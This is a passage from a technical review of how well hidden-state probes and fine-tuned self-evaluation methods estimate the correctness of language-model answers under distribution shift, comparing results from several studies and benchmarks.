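More capable models did better, and from Llama-2-13B-chat upwards the choice among the four probes made almost no difference. This suggests that the language model matters more than the probe, at least among larger models. However, the criterion for success is lenient, since an AUROC of 0.55 would meet it. All eight models belong to one family, in which size, generation and general capability increase together.

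The failure with Llama-2-7B is harder to interpret. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be 1 if the things named belong together and −1 if they don't. On affirmative statements, a and t are always equal, so training on them doesn't determine which one a probe uses. If the probe's score is αt + βa, it equals (α + β)t on affirmative statements and (α − β)t on negated ones. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the probe still works on negated statements, though less well. With α = 0.4 and β = 1, it scores false negated statements above true ones. The hidden states of Llama-2-7B may therefore represent truth, but too weakly relative to association for the probes to work on negated statements.

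Bao and colleagues found another difference between the models when they measured, at each layer, the ratio of the distance between true and false statements to the spread within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio peaked at one layer in the first half of the network. In Llama-2-7B, it peaked only for Spanish–English translations, so whatever separates true from false in that model seems to be specific to the topic.

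A control experiment tested whether probes could succeed without the language model's training. It gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the probes on statements about animals. The four AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 with the real weights. This rules out that the probes had only memorised which words appear in true statements. They could still be relying on word associations, which a model also learns from its training text.

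Probes handled compound statements better than negated ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements beat chance on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though they did noticeably worse with "or" on three topics. The training statements covered every fact in the compounds, so the result shows transfer to a new logical form but not to new facts.

### One signal of correctness or several

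Even a probe that ignores surface cues could fail on a new task if the language model has a different signal of correctness for each skill. Orgad and colleagues tested this on their ten datasets. Five ask for facts (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, a dataset about film roles, and HotpotQA with and without supporting text), two test pronoun resolution (Winobias and Winogrande), and the others cover inference between sentences, arithmetic, and the sentiment of film reviews. They trained each probe on one dataset to detect the language model's own errors.

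For each target dataset, the experiment used the layer and token at which a probe trained on that dataset worked best. Probes were then trained at that position on each of the other nine datasets and tested on the target. Choosing the position this way uses target labels, so the test is somewhat easier for probes than real use would be.

One study scored each pair of datasets with max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC). A probe with an AUROC of 0.30 therefore counts as 0.70, because a reversed signal still shows that the two datasets have something in common. This overstates how well the probe would transfer in practice, since a user without target labels wouldn't know to reverse the ranking. It also means that no score can fall below 0.5, and a useless probe that happens to get 0.45 is scored as 0.55. Most of the scores with Mistral-7B-Instruct exceeded 0.5, but this is weaker evidence for a general signal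 of truth than it looks.

Orgad and colleagues then subtracted the AUROC of a training-free baseline on the same target dataset. The baseline scores an answer by the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, its AUROC is 0.75 on TriviaQA, 0.71 on Math and 0.53 on Winobias. A probe trained on another dataset that reached 0.70 on TriviaQA would therefore beat chance but be 0.05 worse than the baseline. Such probes rarely beat the baseline. Results were similar for the other language models.

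The probes that did carry over mostly did so between datasets that need similar skills. They transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the film roles, which all require recalling facts, and among Winobias, Winogrande and sentence inference, which require common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that language models have many skill-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one. They cannot explain some patterns, such as transfer in only one direction between TriviaQA and Math.

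The subtraction shows that the transferred probes improve little on token probabilities. The probes may still have learned something different, because two scores with the same AUROC can misjudge different answers. If they have learned the same thing, a general signal does exist, namely the model's confidence in its own words. The test is evidence against a further general signal of truth that the output probabilities miss.

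Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by training on many datasets at once. A hyperplane is the boundary that a linear probe draws between right and wrong answers. They trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested on eight datasets from three other tasks: short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion.

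They trained one probe for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, using the head's output at the last token of the text. For each training dataset, they typically kept the one or two heads whose probes were most accurate, and then trained a final probe on all the chosen heads together. They fitted this final probe both with logistic regression, the cross-entropy fit that most linear probes use, and with mass-mean, which sets w to the average hidden state of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones.

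For comparison, the same kinds of probe were trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows each method's accuracy at classifying answers as right or wrong.

| Method | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on the eight datasets | Trained on 41 datasets, tested on the same eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82% | 54% | 69% |
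| Mass-mean probe | 77% | 51% | 70% |
| Asking the model, with a few examples | 63% | 63% | 65% |

The drop from 82% to 54% is consistent with Orgad and colleagues' finding that a probe trained on one dataset transfers poorly to another. Training on many datasets recovers about half of the loss. The probe's lead over the training-free methods depends on the model. With Mistral-7B, the mass-mean probe was right 77% of the time, against 64% for the best alternative, a threshold on sequence probability. With Llama-2-13B-chat, it was right 74% of the time, against 73% for asking the model.

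Liu and colleagues take this as support for a universal truthfulness hyperplane. But their final probe can read up to 82 heads (two for each of the 41 datasets), and a single hyperplane in that space can add up several separate signals. If one head tracks only factual errors and another tracks only arithmetic errors, a probe that sums the two works for both tasks without any shared truthfulness signal. The probe's transfer from 41 datasets to new tasks is therefore compatible with skill-specific signals, provided the training tasks covered the skills that the new tasks need.

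A second difference is that the tested model did not produce the false answers. If a dataset included wrong options, one was picked at random, and for most open-ended datasets GPT-4 wrote a convincing false answer. A model that has learned that Canberra is Australia's capital may represent "Sydney" as false when someone else writes it. If the model itself answers "Sydney", it may not have learned the fact, and then its hidden states would not mark the answer as false. Detecting false answers from other sources is probably easier than detecting the model's own errors.

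A probe could also learn to tell GPT-4's writing from the reference answers, a cue that would carry over to any dataset built the same way. The results on summaries fit this explanation. When the training data included the test datasets' own training sets, logistic regression reached 90% on XSum and 96% on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 67% on Natural Questions. However, the mass-mean probe trained on other tasks still reached 73% on Story Cloze, which asks for the right ending to a story and comes with its own wrong endings rather than ones written by GPT-4.

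Bao and colleagues tested a case closer to Orgad and colleagues' test. They trained probes on simple factual statements and report that the probes generalise to MMLU questions and to TriviaQA answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written itself. However, statements about cities and trivia answers both depend on recalled facts, and Orgad and colleagues also found transfer between tasks of that kind.

| | Source of the training data | Who made the errors | What counts as transfer |
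|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | One dataset | The tested model | A higher AUROC than the lowest token logit |
| Liu and colleagues | 41 datasets | GPT models, or the authors of the datasets | Accuracy above chance and above two baselines |
| Bao and colleagues, negation test | Affirmative statements on one topic | The authors of the statements | AUROC above 0.5 |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from these differences in design. A probe can separate true statements from false ones across many tasks yet add nothing to token probabilities when judging the model's own mistakes. ProbeDrift supports this reading, because its leave-one-out setting combines varied training data with the model's own errors. With Llama on short answers, SAPLMA did much better after training on nine varied datasets than on medical questions alone, but still worse than MSP. The remaining disagreement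 is about how to interpret success, because none of these experiments shows whether a successful probe has found one universal signal or learned to combine several.

### What more training data should change

In ProbeDrift, more of the same data barely helped, which suggests that a lack of examples was not the only reason probes did badly. With twice as many source examples, the PRR after different-task training fell from 0.30 to 0.17, though results in that setting are noisy.

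If correctness lies along a different direction in the target domain, more source data cannot fix the probe. The probe needs labelled answers from the target domain, or from a dataset where correctness lies along the same direction as in the target.

If a model has separate correctness signals for separate skills, the choice of datasets added to a probe's training should matter more than their size. Adding arithmetic problems, for example, should help the probe on arithmetic but do little for it on trivia. Liu and colleagues' results fit the prediction about size. Accuracy on new tasks generally rose as they increased the number of training tasks from one to 14, but ten examples per dataset (about 400 in total) did about as well as 800 per dataset (tens of thousands in total). They did not test whether the gain from adding tasks came from datasets that shared a skill with the target.

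If a probe relies on surface cues, training it on varied datasets should also help, though for a different reason. Suppose long answers tend to be right in one dataset and wrong in another. A probe trained on both can't rely on length, so it gives more weight to features that hold in both. But adding datasets doesn't remove a cue that they all share, such as one that comes from using the same grader or the same source of false answers.

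Variety alone therefore can't show which cause is at work, but changing the content of the training data could. Adding negated statements would make association and truth disagree, so a probe could no longer rely on association to predict truth. Adding both right and wrong answers to the same question would make topic useless as a cue. If a probe trained on such data still failed on a new skill, the failure would be less likely to come from surface cues and more likely to come from separate signals.

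## Making a probe hold up without labels from the new domain

Liu and colleagues made probes more robust by training them on many datasets. A developer with no graded answers from the new domain can also change the layer and tokens the probe reads, the features it computes from them, the grader that labels its training data, or the quantity it is trained to predict. Another option is to use the probe only on answers similar to its training data and a training-free score on the rest.

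### Layer and tokens

Stacey and colleagues tested many of these choices one at a time. To save computation, they used only three test datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA) and three of the five ProbeDrift settings. Their standard probe was SAPLMA on the middle layer. They averaged hidden states over the answer's tokens and used AlignScore grades as labels. The table gives PRR averaged over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

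| What the probe reads | In distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, average over the answer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Middle layer, random token of the answer | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Middle layer, last token of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Attention to the previous token | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

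A probe that reads the middle layer instead of the last scores only 0.06 higher on familiar data, but 0.30 higher after training on a different task. The last-layer results are noisy. With Llama on SciQ, the published last-layer probe scored −0.33 after different-task training, while five repeated runs averaged −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.18. Five middle-layer runs averaged 0.29, so one bad run doesn't explain the gap.

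The pattern also holds on average over six language models. After different-task training, PRR was 0.20 at the middle layer, 0.20 four layers later and 0.05 at the last layer. Twelve layers before the middle, it was 0.08, and the probe was much weaker on familiar data too. Qwen2.5-3B is an exception, as its probes worked best eight layers after the middle, with a leave-one-out PRR of 0.34 compared with 0.09 at the middle.

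Stacey and colleagues don't explain why the last layer transfers badly. It may mainly serve to predict the next token, which would make its hidden states depend heavily on wording and format, and these change between datasets. Several papers on new methods use a last-layer probe as their baseline, which makes the new method look more robust than it would against a middle-layer probe.

The choice of token has a similar effect. Across the six models, probes that averaged over the answer's tokens and probes that read only the last token had nearly the same PRR on familiar data (0.59 and 0.57) and the same leave-one-out PRR (0.27). After different-task training, averaging scored 0.20 and the last token 0.08. Averaging scored higher for every model, though only by 0.01 for Falcon-7B. With Llama and Gemma, even a random token from the answer scored higher than the last one after different-task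 training (0.20 compared with 0.09). A probe that reads only the last token may depend too much on format, since that token is often part of the answer in trivia but usually a full stop in a summary.

These options perform almost the same on held-back source answers. Holding out a whole dataset shows the advantage of the middle layer, but the advantage of averaging appears only when the task changes too. The safest check is therefore to hold out all datasets of one task, if a developer has more than one task to train on.

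The gains above come from short answers, and none of this helps with long answers graded by AlignScore. Stacey and colleagues varied the layer, the tokens and the probe's architecture only on PubMedQA, and every leave-one-out PRR was between −0.16 and 0.01.

### Compressed features

A probe can also read a few summary numbers instead of the whole hidden state. The most robust summary that Srey and colleagues tested is internal variance, which consists of three numbers. One is circular variance, which measures how much the layers disagree in direction. Let $\bar h_l$ be the hidden state at layer l averaged over the answer's tokens, and K the number of layers. Circular variance is

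$$1-\left\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\frac{\bar h_l}{\|\bar h_l\|}\right\|.$$

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction. If the vectors from all layers point the same way, their average has length 1, so the circular variance, which is one minus that length, is 0. For two layers whose vectors are at right angles, it is 0.29.

Another of the three numbers is 1/K times the log-determinant of the layers' covariance matrix. This matrix measures how similarly the layers vary across the dimensions of the hidden state, and the number is very low when the layers are nearly copies of each other. The last number is the mean token entropy.

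A linear probe on three numbers has only four parameters, compared with 4,097 for one on a Llama hidden state, so it can memorise little about topics or phrasing. That may be why the performance of internal variance barely dropped when Qwen-3-8B probes were tested on a different group of datasets. It scored about 0.11 higher than averaged hidden states there, although it scores about 0.07 lower on familiar data.

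A small feature isn't necessarily robust. Srey and colleagues also count the ten largest next-token probabilities among the features that keep more of their performance, but these scored 0.59 on a different group, below hidden states. Their drop of about 0.17 from their in-distribution average was close to the drop of about 0.19 for hidden states. No single feature was best for both Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

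Srey and colleagues then trained probes on about 7,000 answers pooled from all seven benchmarks and tested them on claims from long texts about eight subjects, without using labels from those texts for training. The table gives average AUROC for the probes and, for comparison, two training-free scores.

| Estimator | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
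| Probe on the lookback ratio | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the ten largest token probabilities at every layer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Probe on internal variance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Mean token entropy (training-free) | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples (training-free) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Internal variance transfers much better than the last hidden state with Qwen and Llama, but it only matches mean token entropy, which is one of its three inputs. Training on 7,000 graded answers therefore gave no measurable advantage over a score that needs no graded answers. Srey and colleagues describe these probes as a reasonable starting point that a developer can later adapt with labels from the new domain. They also say the probes take less compute than sampling because they need only one answer, but entropy also needs only one.

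A probe can read the hidden states of a different model from the one that wrote the text. When the smaller Qwen3-4B read claims written by Qwen-3-8B, a pooled probe on its internal variance had an AUROC of 0.69, about the same as when the probe read the writer's own states. With Gemma-3-12B as the reader, the AUROC was 0.64. A probe can therefore score text from commercial services that hide their internals. The results also suggest that part of what the feature measures is how surprising a claim is to any competent model, rather than information specific to the model that wrote it.

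### Better labels

A language-model judge improves the labels more on some datasets than on others. In the human check by Srey and colleagues, the judge agreed with the person on 98% of TriviaQA answers and 97% of PopQA answers, while text matching with ROUGE-L agreed on 85% and 95%. Text matching was nearly useless only on SciQ.

A judge can also fail to produce useful labels. Srey and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, their judge for short answers, on 104 claims about books, and it accepted all of them. A probe can't learn anything from identical labels, so they used GPT-5.4 mini to judge the long texts.

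Stacey and colleagues tested whether better labels also help under shift. They trained the same probe once on AlignScore grades and once on GPT-5 grades, then graded the test answers in several ways. The table gives PRR with Llama, averaged over SciQ and TriviaQA.

| Training labels | Test grader | In distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
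| GPT-5 | AlignScore | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| AlignScore | ROUGE-L | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Using GPT-5 for both training and test grades gives the best results, but partly because the same model grades both. ROUGE-L is a fairer test because neither probe was trained on it. On familiar data, the probe trained on GPT-5's grades does 0.16 worse by ROUGE-L than the one trained on AlignScore's. Under shift, the two are about level in the leave-one-out setting, and the one trained on GPT-5's grades is 0.07 ahead after different-task training. A plausible explanation is that AlignScore and ROUGE-L reward some of the same quirks of wording, which a probe can learn from AlignScore but which don't carry over to other datasets.

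Training on GPT-5's labels raises the probe's score, but the probe still loses about the same proportion of it under distribution shift. When GPT-5 grades the test, the probes trained with and without its labels both keep a little over 80% of their in-distribution PRR in the leave-one-out setting, and about two-thirds after different-task training. On short answers, judge labels are worth using, but they help only modestly under shift. The choice of training grader matters more on long answers, because the PubMedQA probe trained on GPT-5's grades was useful only when GPT-5 also graded the test. For long answers, a developer should first decide what counts as correct, then choose a training grader that applies that standard.

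### Small and large probes

Stacey and colleagues report that linear probes can be substantially less robust than other architectures, whereas Srey and colleagues report that larger probes generally transfer worse than linear ones. ProbeDrift's comparison of architectures resolves most of this apparent conflict. It gives PRR for probes that all read the middle layer, averaged over Llama and Gemma.

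| Architecture | In distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (four layers) | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| UHead, one transformer layer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| UHead, two transformer layers | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, exact solution with a weight penalty | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
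| Linear, exact solution after dimension reduction | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The linear probe trained by gradient descent is about as robust as the others, but the linear probe fitted by solving the least-squares equations exactly is weak. An exact solution is risky because a Llama hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the training set has only 1,800 answers. With more weights than examples, the solution can reproduce every training grade, including the wrong ones. Gradient descent moves towards that solution in small steps and usually stops well short of it.

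The results of the other two exact fits support this explanation. One adds a penalty on large weights,

$$\min_{w,b}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other first reduces each hidden state to the few directions in which the training answers vary most. Both limit how closely the probe can fit its training data, and both improve every column.

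Srey and colleagues trained their linear probes by gradient descent and stopped early, so these are the robust kind in the table. They also compared linear probes with larger ones under harder conditions, using fewer training examples from less varied data. In one test with Qwen-3-8B, they trained on 128 labelled claims from biographies. A small neural network had an AUROC of 0.74 on similar biographies, against 0.72 for a linear probe. On the eight other sets of texts, the network scored 0.57 and the linear probe 0.61. The extra layers of SAPLMA do not cause this kind of loss with 1,800 training examples, which come from nine datasets in the leave-one-out setting. A linear probe trained by gradient descent is a sensible default when labels are few, and extra capacity is unlikely to help much even with more labels.

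The training procedure may also partly explain why Lookback Lens did poorly in ProbeDrift but very well in Srey and colleagues' tests. Stacey and colleagues replaced its original logistic regression with an exact least-squares fit because the least-squares implementation accepts partial grades. With 1,024 inputs and 1,800 examples, such a fit is probably unstable, though they did not test whether gradient descent would have improved it.

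### Predicting semantic entropy instead of correctness

All the probes so far learn from correctness labels. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict the model's semantic entropy from a single answer, which requires no grades at all. The procedure has four steps:

1. The language model answers each training question greedily, and the developer stores one hidden state, either from the end of the question or from the end of the answer.
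2. The model samples ten more answers at a temperature of 1, and the developer computes the semantic entropy from the share of samples in each group of meanings.
3. A threshold divides the entropies into "high" and "low".
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the high or low label from the stored hidden state.

In step 3, Kossen and colleagues split the entropies into a low and a high group, using the threshold that minimizes the sum of squared distances between each entropy and its group's mean. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.0. A threshold between 0.8 and 1.6 gives a total of 0.41, while one between 0.3 and 0.8 gives 0.79, so 0.8 counts as low.

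At test time, the probe takes one hidden state and returns the probability that the semantic entropy is high. If that hidden state comes from the end of the question, the probe can flag a risky question before the model writes anything.

Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy should be easier to extract than correctness because it is a property of the model itself. Correctness also depends on facts outside the model and on a grader who may be wrong. Across four question-answering datasets and five language models, their semantic entropy probes generalised better to unseen tasks than probes trained on correctness labels, but performed worse than sampling methods that need about ten times the computation.

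The comparison is more trustworthy than most. Of the 13 papers on shift in the survey by Stacey and colleagues, this is the only one with both a strong training-free baseline and a probe on a hidden state from inside the network. But it tested only leave-one-out shift, and all four datasets are for question answering. The paper's probability baseline also corrects for length, as perplexity does, so the results don't show whether entropy probes would beat MSP. On ProbeDrift's short answers, semantic entropy itself trailed MSP, and a probe that approximates it would probably not close that gap.

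The probes also share the weaknesses of semantic entropy, which they are trained to predict. When the model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, the training label is "low" entropy, so the probe learns to treat the error as a confident answer. Probes trained on correctness caught many of these errors in Tan and colleagues' tests. Long texts are also a problem for semantic entropy, and the "long" answers that Kossen and colleagues tested were only single sentences.

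Semantic entropy probes have one main practical advantage under shift, which is that a developer can train them on questions from the new domain. Kossen and colleagues note that any suitable set of unlabelled questions will do. For example, a company could have its model write 11,000 answers to 1,000 old customer questions and train a probe on them without grading any. There would then be no shift between training and use, though the probe could still only predict how consistent the model is.

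### Adding token probabilities to a probe

Token probabilities need no training, so they seem like natural extra inputs for a probe. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, call such inputs data-agnostic features and tested whether they help a probe generalise to a new domain. For multiple choice, they used the model's probabilities for the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy. For short answers, they used the average and maximum negative log-probability of the tokens, and the average and maximum entropy of the next-token distribution.

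The estimator is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses a middle-layer hidden state at the last token of the answer. Without the extra features, it transferred badly. With Llama-2-7B on SWAG, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, AUROC was 0.78 after training on SWAG. It was 0.53 after training on reading-comprehension questions from RACE, 0.55 after training on MMLU, and 0.55 after training on both RACE and MMLU.

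Adding the token probabilities improved generalisation in most cases but made it worse in others. Ha and Vo suspected that a handful of probabilities had too little influence among 4,096 hidden-state numbers, so they kept only the 300 hidden-state numbers that correlated most strongly with the labels. This did not consistently help. They also ranked the inputs by how much the forest relied on them. The successful cases were those where the probabilities ranked above the hidden-state numbers. In some failures, the probabilities were mixed among lower-ranked hidden-state numbers.

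On the source dataset, hidden states often predict correctness better than the probabilities do, so a probe that fits the source well will rely on them. Nothing in the source data indicates that the probabilities will remain useful elsewhere and the hidden states will not, so training on it can't make the forest rely more on the probabilities.

The same problem appears in ProbeDrift with SATRMD, a variant of SATMD that uses a separate reference set to correct the distance from known correct answers. With Llama on short answers, adding MSP as an input raised SATRMD's PRR from 0.47 to 0.60 on familiar data. In the leave-one-out setting, the combination scored only 0.30, even though MSP alone would have scored 0.57.

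### Backing off to MSP

The alternative is to set the weights by a rule instead of learning them. HUQ-SATMD, the earlier hybrid, mixes SATMD into MSP only for answers unlike the training data, on the reasoning that a large distance from known correct answers suggests an error. Under a large shift, however, almost every answer is far from the training data, so the distance does little to identify the wrong ones. HUQ-SATMD also gives the trained part the most influence where that part is least reliable.

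Stacey and colleagues reversed the rule in their Hybrid Back-Off, or HBO, which trusts the probe on familiar answers and MSP on unfamiliar ones. It first measures the Mahalanobis distance of a new answer's hidden state from the training data. It then ranks this distance among those of the N training answers, and divides the rank by N + 1 to get R, a number between 0 and 1. The weight on MSP is

$$W_{\mathrm{MSP}} = \min(R + 0.5,\; 1),$$

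and the rest of the weight goes to SAPLMA. Because the two scores are on different scales, HBO replaces each with its rank among the test answers before combining them.

Suppose a new answer is closer to the training data than 80% of the training answers are, so R is 0.2 and MSP has a weight of 0.7. If MSP ranks the answer as more uncertain than 40% of the test answers and SAPLMA ranks it as more uncertain than 90%, the combined uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. Any answer farther from the training data than the median training answer gets its score from MSP alone.

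The table compares these methods on short answers.

| Estimator | In distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | |
| SATRMD with MSP as an input | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| HBO | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
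| MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | | | | | |
| SATRMD with MSP as an input | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| HBO | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| MSP | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the last three columns, HBO equals MSP to two decimal places for both models, probably because nearly every answer lies beyond the median distance, so the probe has no influence. HBO therefore stops the probe from hurting performance in a new domain, but doesn't make the probe work there. Its gain is on familiar data, where it beats both MSP and SAPLMA with both models.

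The leave-one-out results are less clear. HBO is 0.04 ahead of MSP with Llama and 0.03 behind it with Gemma. Stacey and colleagues used SciQ to choose between two versions of the weighting rule, which could favour HBO on that dataset. Without SciQ, HBO's lead over MSP with Llama shrinks to 0.02.

HBO fails on long answers because the score it falls back on is no better than chance. On familiar data, SAPLMA alone had a PRR of 0.32 on long answers with both Gemma and Llama. HBO reduced this to 0.03 with Gemma and 0.20 with Llama. Under shift, HBO's PRR stayed between −0.10 and 0.03 with both models. Stacey and colleagues designed HBO for short answers and left long ones to future work.

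HBO also needs the whole test set at once, because it ranks each answer's scores against those of the others. A system that answers questions one at a time can't do this, but it could probably rank each new score against a stored sample of unlabelled answers from the new domain, though Stacey and colleagues did not test this. HBO outputs a weighted rank rather than a probability, so developers who want to show users a confidence would still need labelled answers to calibrate it.

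The distance rule can only detect unfamiliar hidden states, so it would also miss a domain where the hidden states look familiar but their relation to correctness has changed. HBO would then continue to use the probe and could score below MSP.

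## Fine-tuning a language model to judge its own answers

A probe leaves the language model unchanged, so it can only use what the hidden states already contain. Fine-tuning on graded answers changes the hidden states too. If $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the hidden state after question x and answer y, and θ stands for the language model's weights, the confidence is

$$p = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot h_\theta(x,y) + b\bigr).$$

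Training a probe adjusts only w and b, whereas fine-tuning also adjusts θ. Fine-tuning could in principle move the correctness signals for trivia and arithmetic onto the same direction, which no choice of w can do. But adjusting far more weights also gives the estimator more ways to fit quirks of the source domain.

### Predicting whether the model knows the answer

In an early large test at the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*). Unlike P(True), which is the estimated probability that a particular answer is correct, P(IK) is estimated from the question before the model has written anything.

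To get labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times labeled "known" and 10 times labeled "not known". Cross-entropy is then lowest at a prediction of 0.67, so the model learns how often it would be right. They added a small output layer that produces one number at the last token of the question, and trained it together with all the model's weights.

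For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, they compared training on TriviaQA alone with training on the first four tasks in the table. Lambada asks for the last word of a passage. Neither training set included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Test set | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
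|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained estimator ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its confidences were at the wrong level, so its Brier score was more than four times that of the estimator trained on arithmetic. On Lambada, it gave low confidence to nearly everything and scored much worse than a constant 0.5 would. Across the new tasks, it was mostly underconfident. Training on four tasks improved the ranking on GSM8K, an unseen task, but made the estimator overconfident there instead of underconfident.

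P(IK) depends on more than a question's topic. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%, although the training set contained only questions without accompanying text.

To test whether P(IK) measures a model's own knowledge or just how hard a question is, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, on different text. On trivia questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On questions that only B got right, A's was 0.41 and B's was 0.48. P(IK) therefore reflected each model's own knowledge to some extent, but the differences of 0.05 to 0.07 are small.

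### Training with a prompt and a penalty

Kapoor and colleagues compared three estimators trained on the same graded answers:

- Probe is a small neural network on the last layer's hidden state, with the language model frozen.
- LoRA uses the same network but also trains small matrices added to the language model.
- LoRA + Prompt has no separate network. The prompt contains the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The confidence comes from the probabilities of those two options, as in P(True).

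LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. Kapoor and colleagues gave B eight columns and A eight rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, training then adjusts 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. The adapted model only judges answers that the original model writes, so scoring takes a switch of weights and another pass through the network.

The training set contained about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmarks, including science exams, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. Kapoor and colleagues held back 2,000 of them to fit a temperature. They used Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral 7B, along with the instruction-tuned version of each.

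A model that trains only to predict labels can drift far from the original. To limit this, they added a penalty on the difference between the original model's next-token probabilities p and the fine-tuned model's q, measured on the answer text. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q),$$

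where $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_t p_t \log(p_t/m_t)$ over the possible next tokens t. It is zero when the two models agree. On average over the six models, the penalty cut ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%. Staying close to the original model therefore mattered mainly for calibration. This may be because the penalty stops the model from becoming overconfident on its training labels, though the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

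The test set, MMLU, was not one of the 16 benchmarks, so even the main results involve a shift to a new dataset. On multiple-choice MMLU, the frozen Probe alone beat the training-free baselines. On the open-ended version, good results needed both LoRA and the prompt. With LoRA + Prompt, about 1,000 labels were enough to beat the baselines.

### Transfer to new subjects, formats and tasks

LoRA + Prompt did about equally well on all of MMLU's broad subject groups, including the social sciences, which the training mix barely covered.

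A change of question format was harder for the estimators. Kapoor and colleagues trained them on multiple-choice questions and tested them on open-ended ones, then did the reverse. Transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder than the reverse, and the frozen Probe did not transfer well. LoRA + Prompt lost little, and even beat a Probe trained on open-ended questions. This is the best evidence that changing the hidden states helps transfer, because the two methods used the same labels and differed only in which part of the system was trained.

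Another test used SelfAware, a dataset that mixes answerable questions with ones that have no known answer. LoRA + Prompt assigned lower confidence to the unanswerable questions than prompting alone did, and its confidences on the answerable ones were calibrated.

The largest shift was to programming, which the training mix did not contain. The models wrote Python solutions to 62 easy problems, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test. The table compares LoRA + Prompt and P(True), each using a temperature fitted on the original training mix.

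| Model | Correct programs | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, LoRA + Prompt | ECE, P(True) | ECE, LoRA + Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
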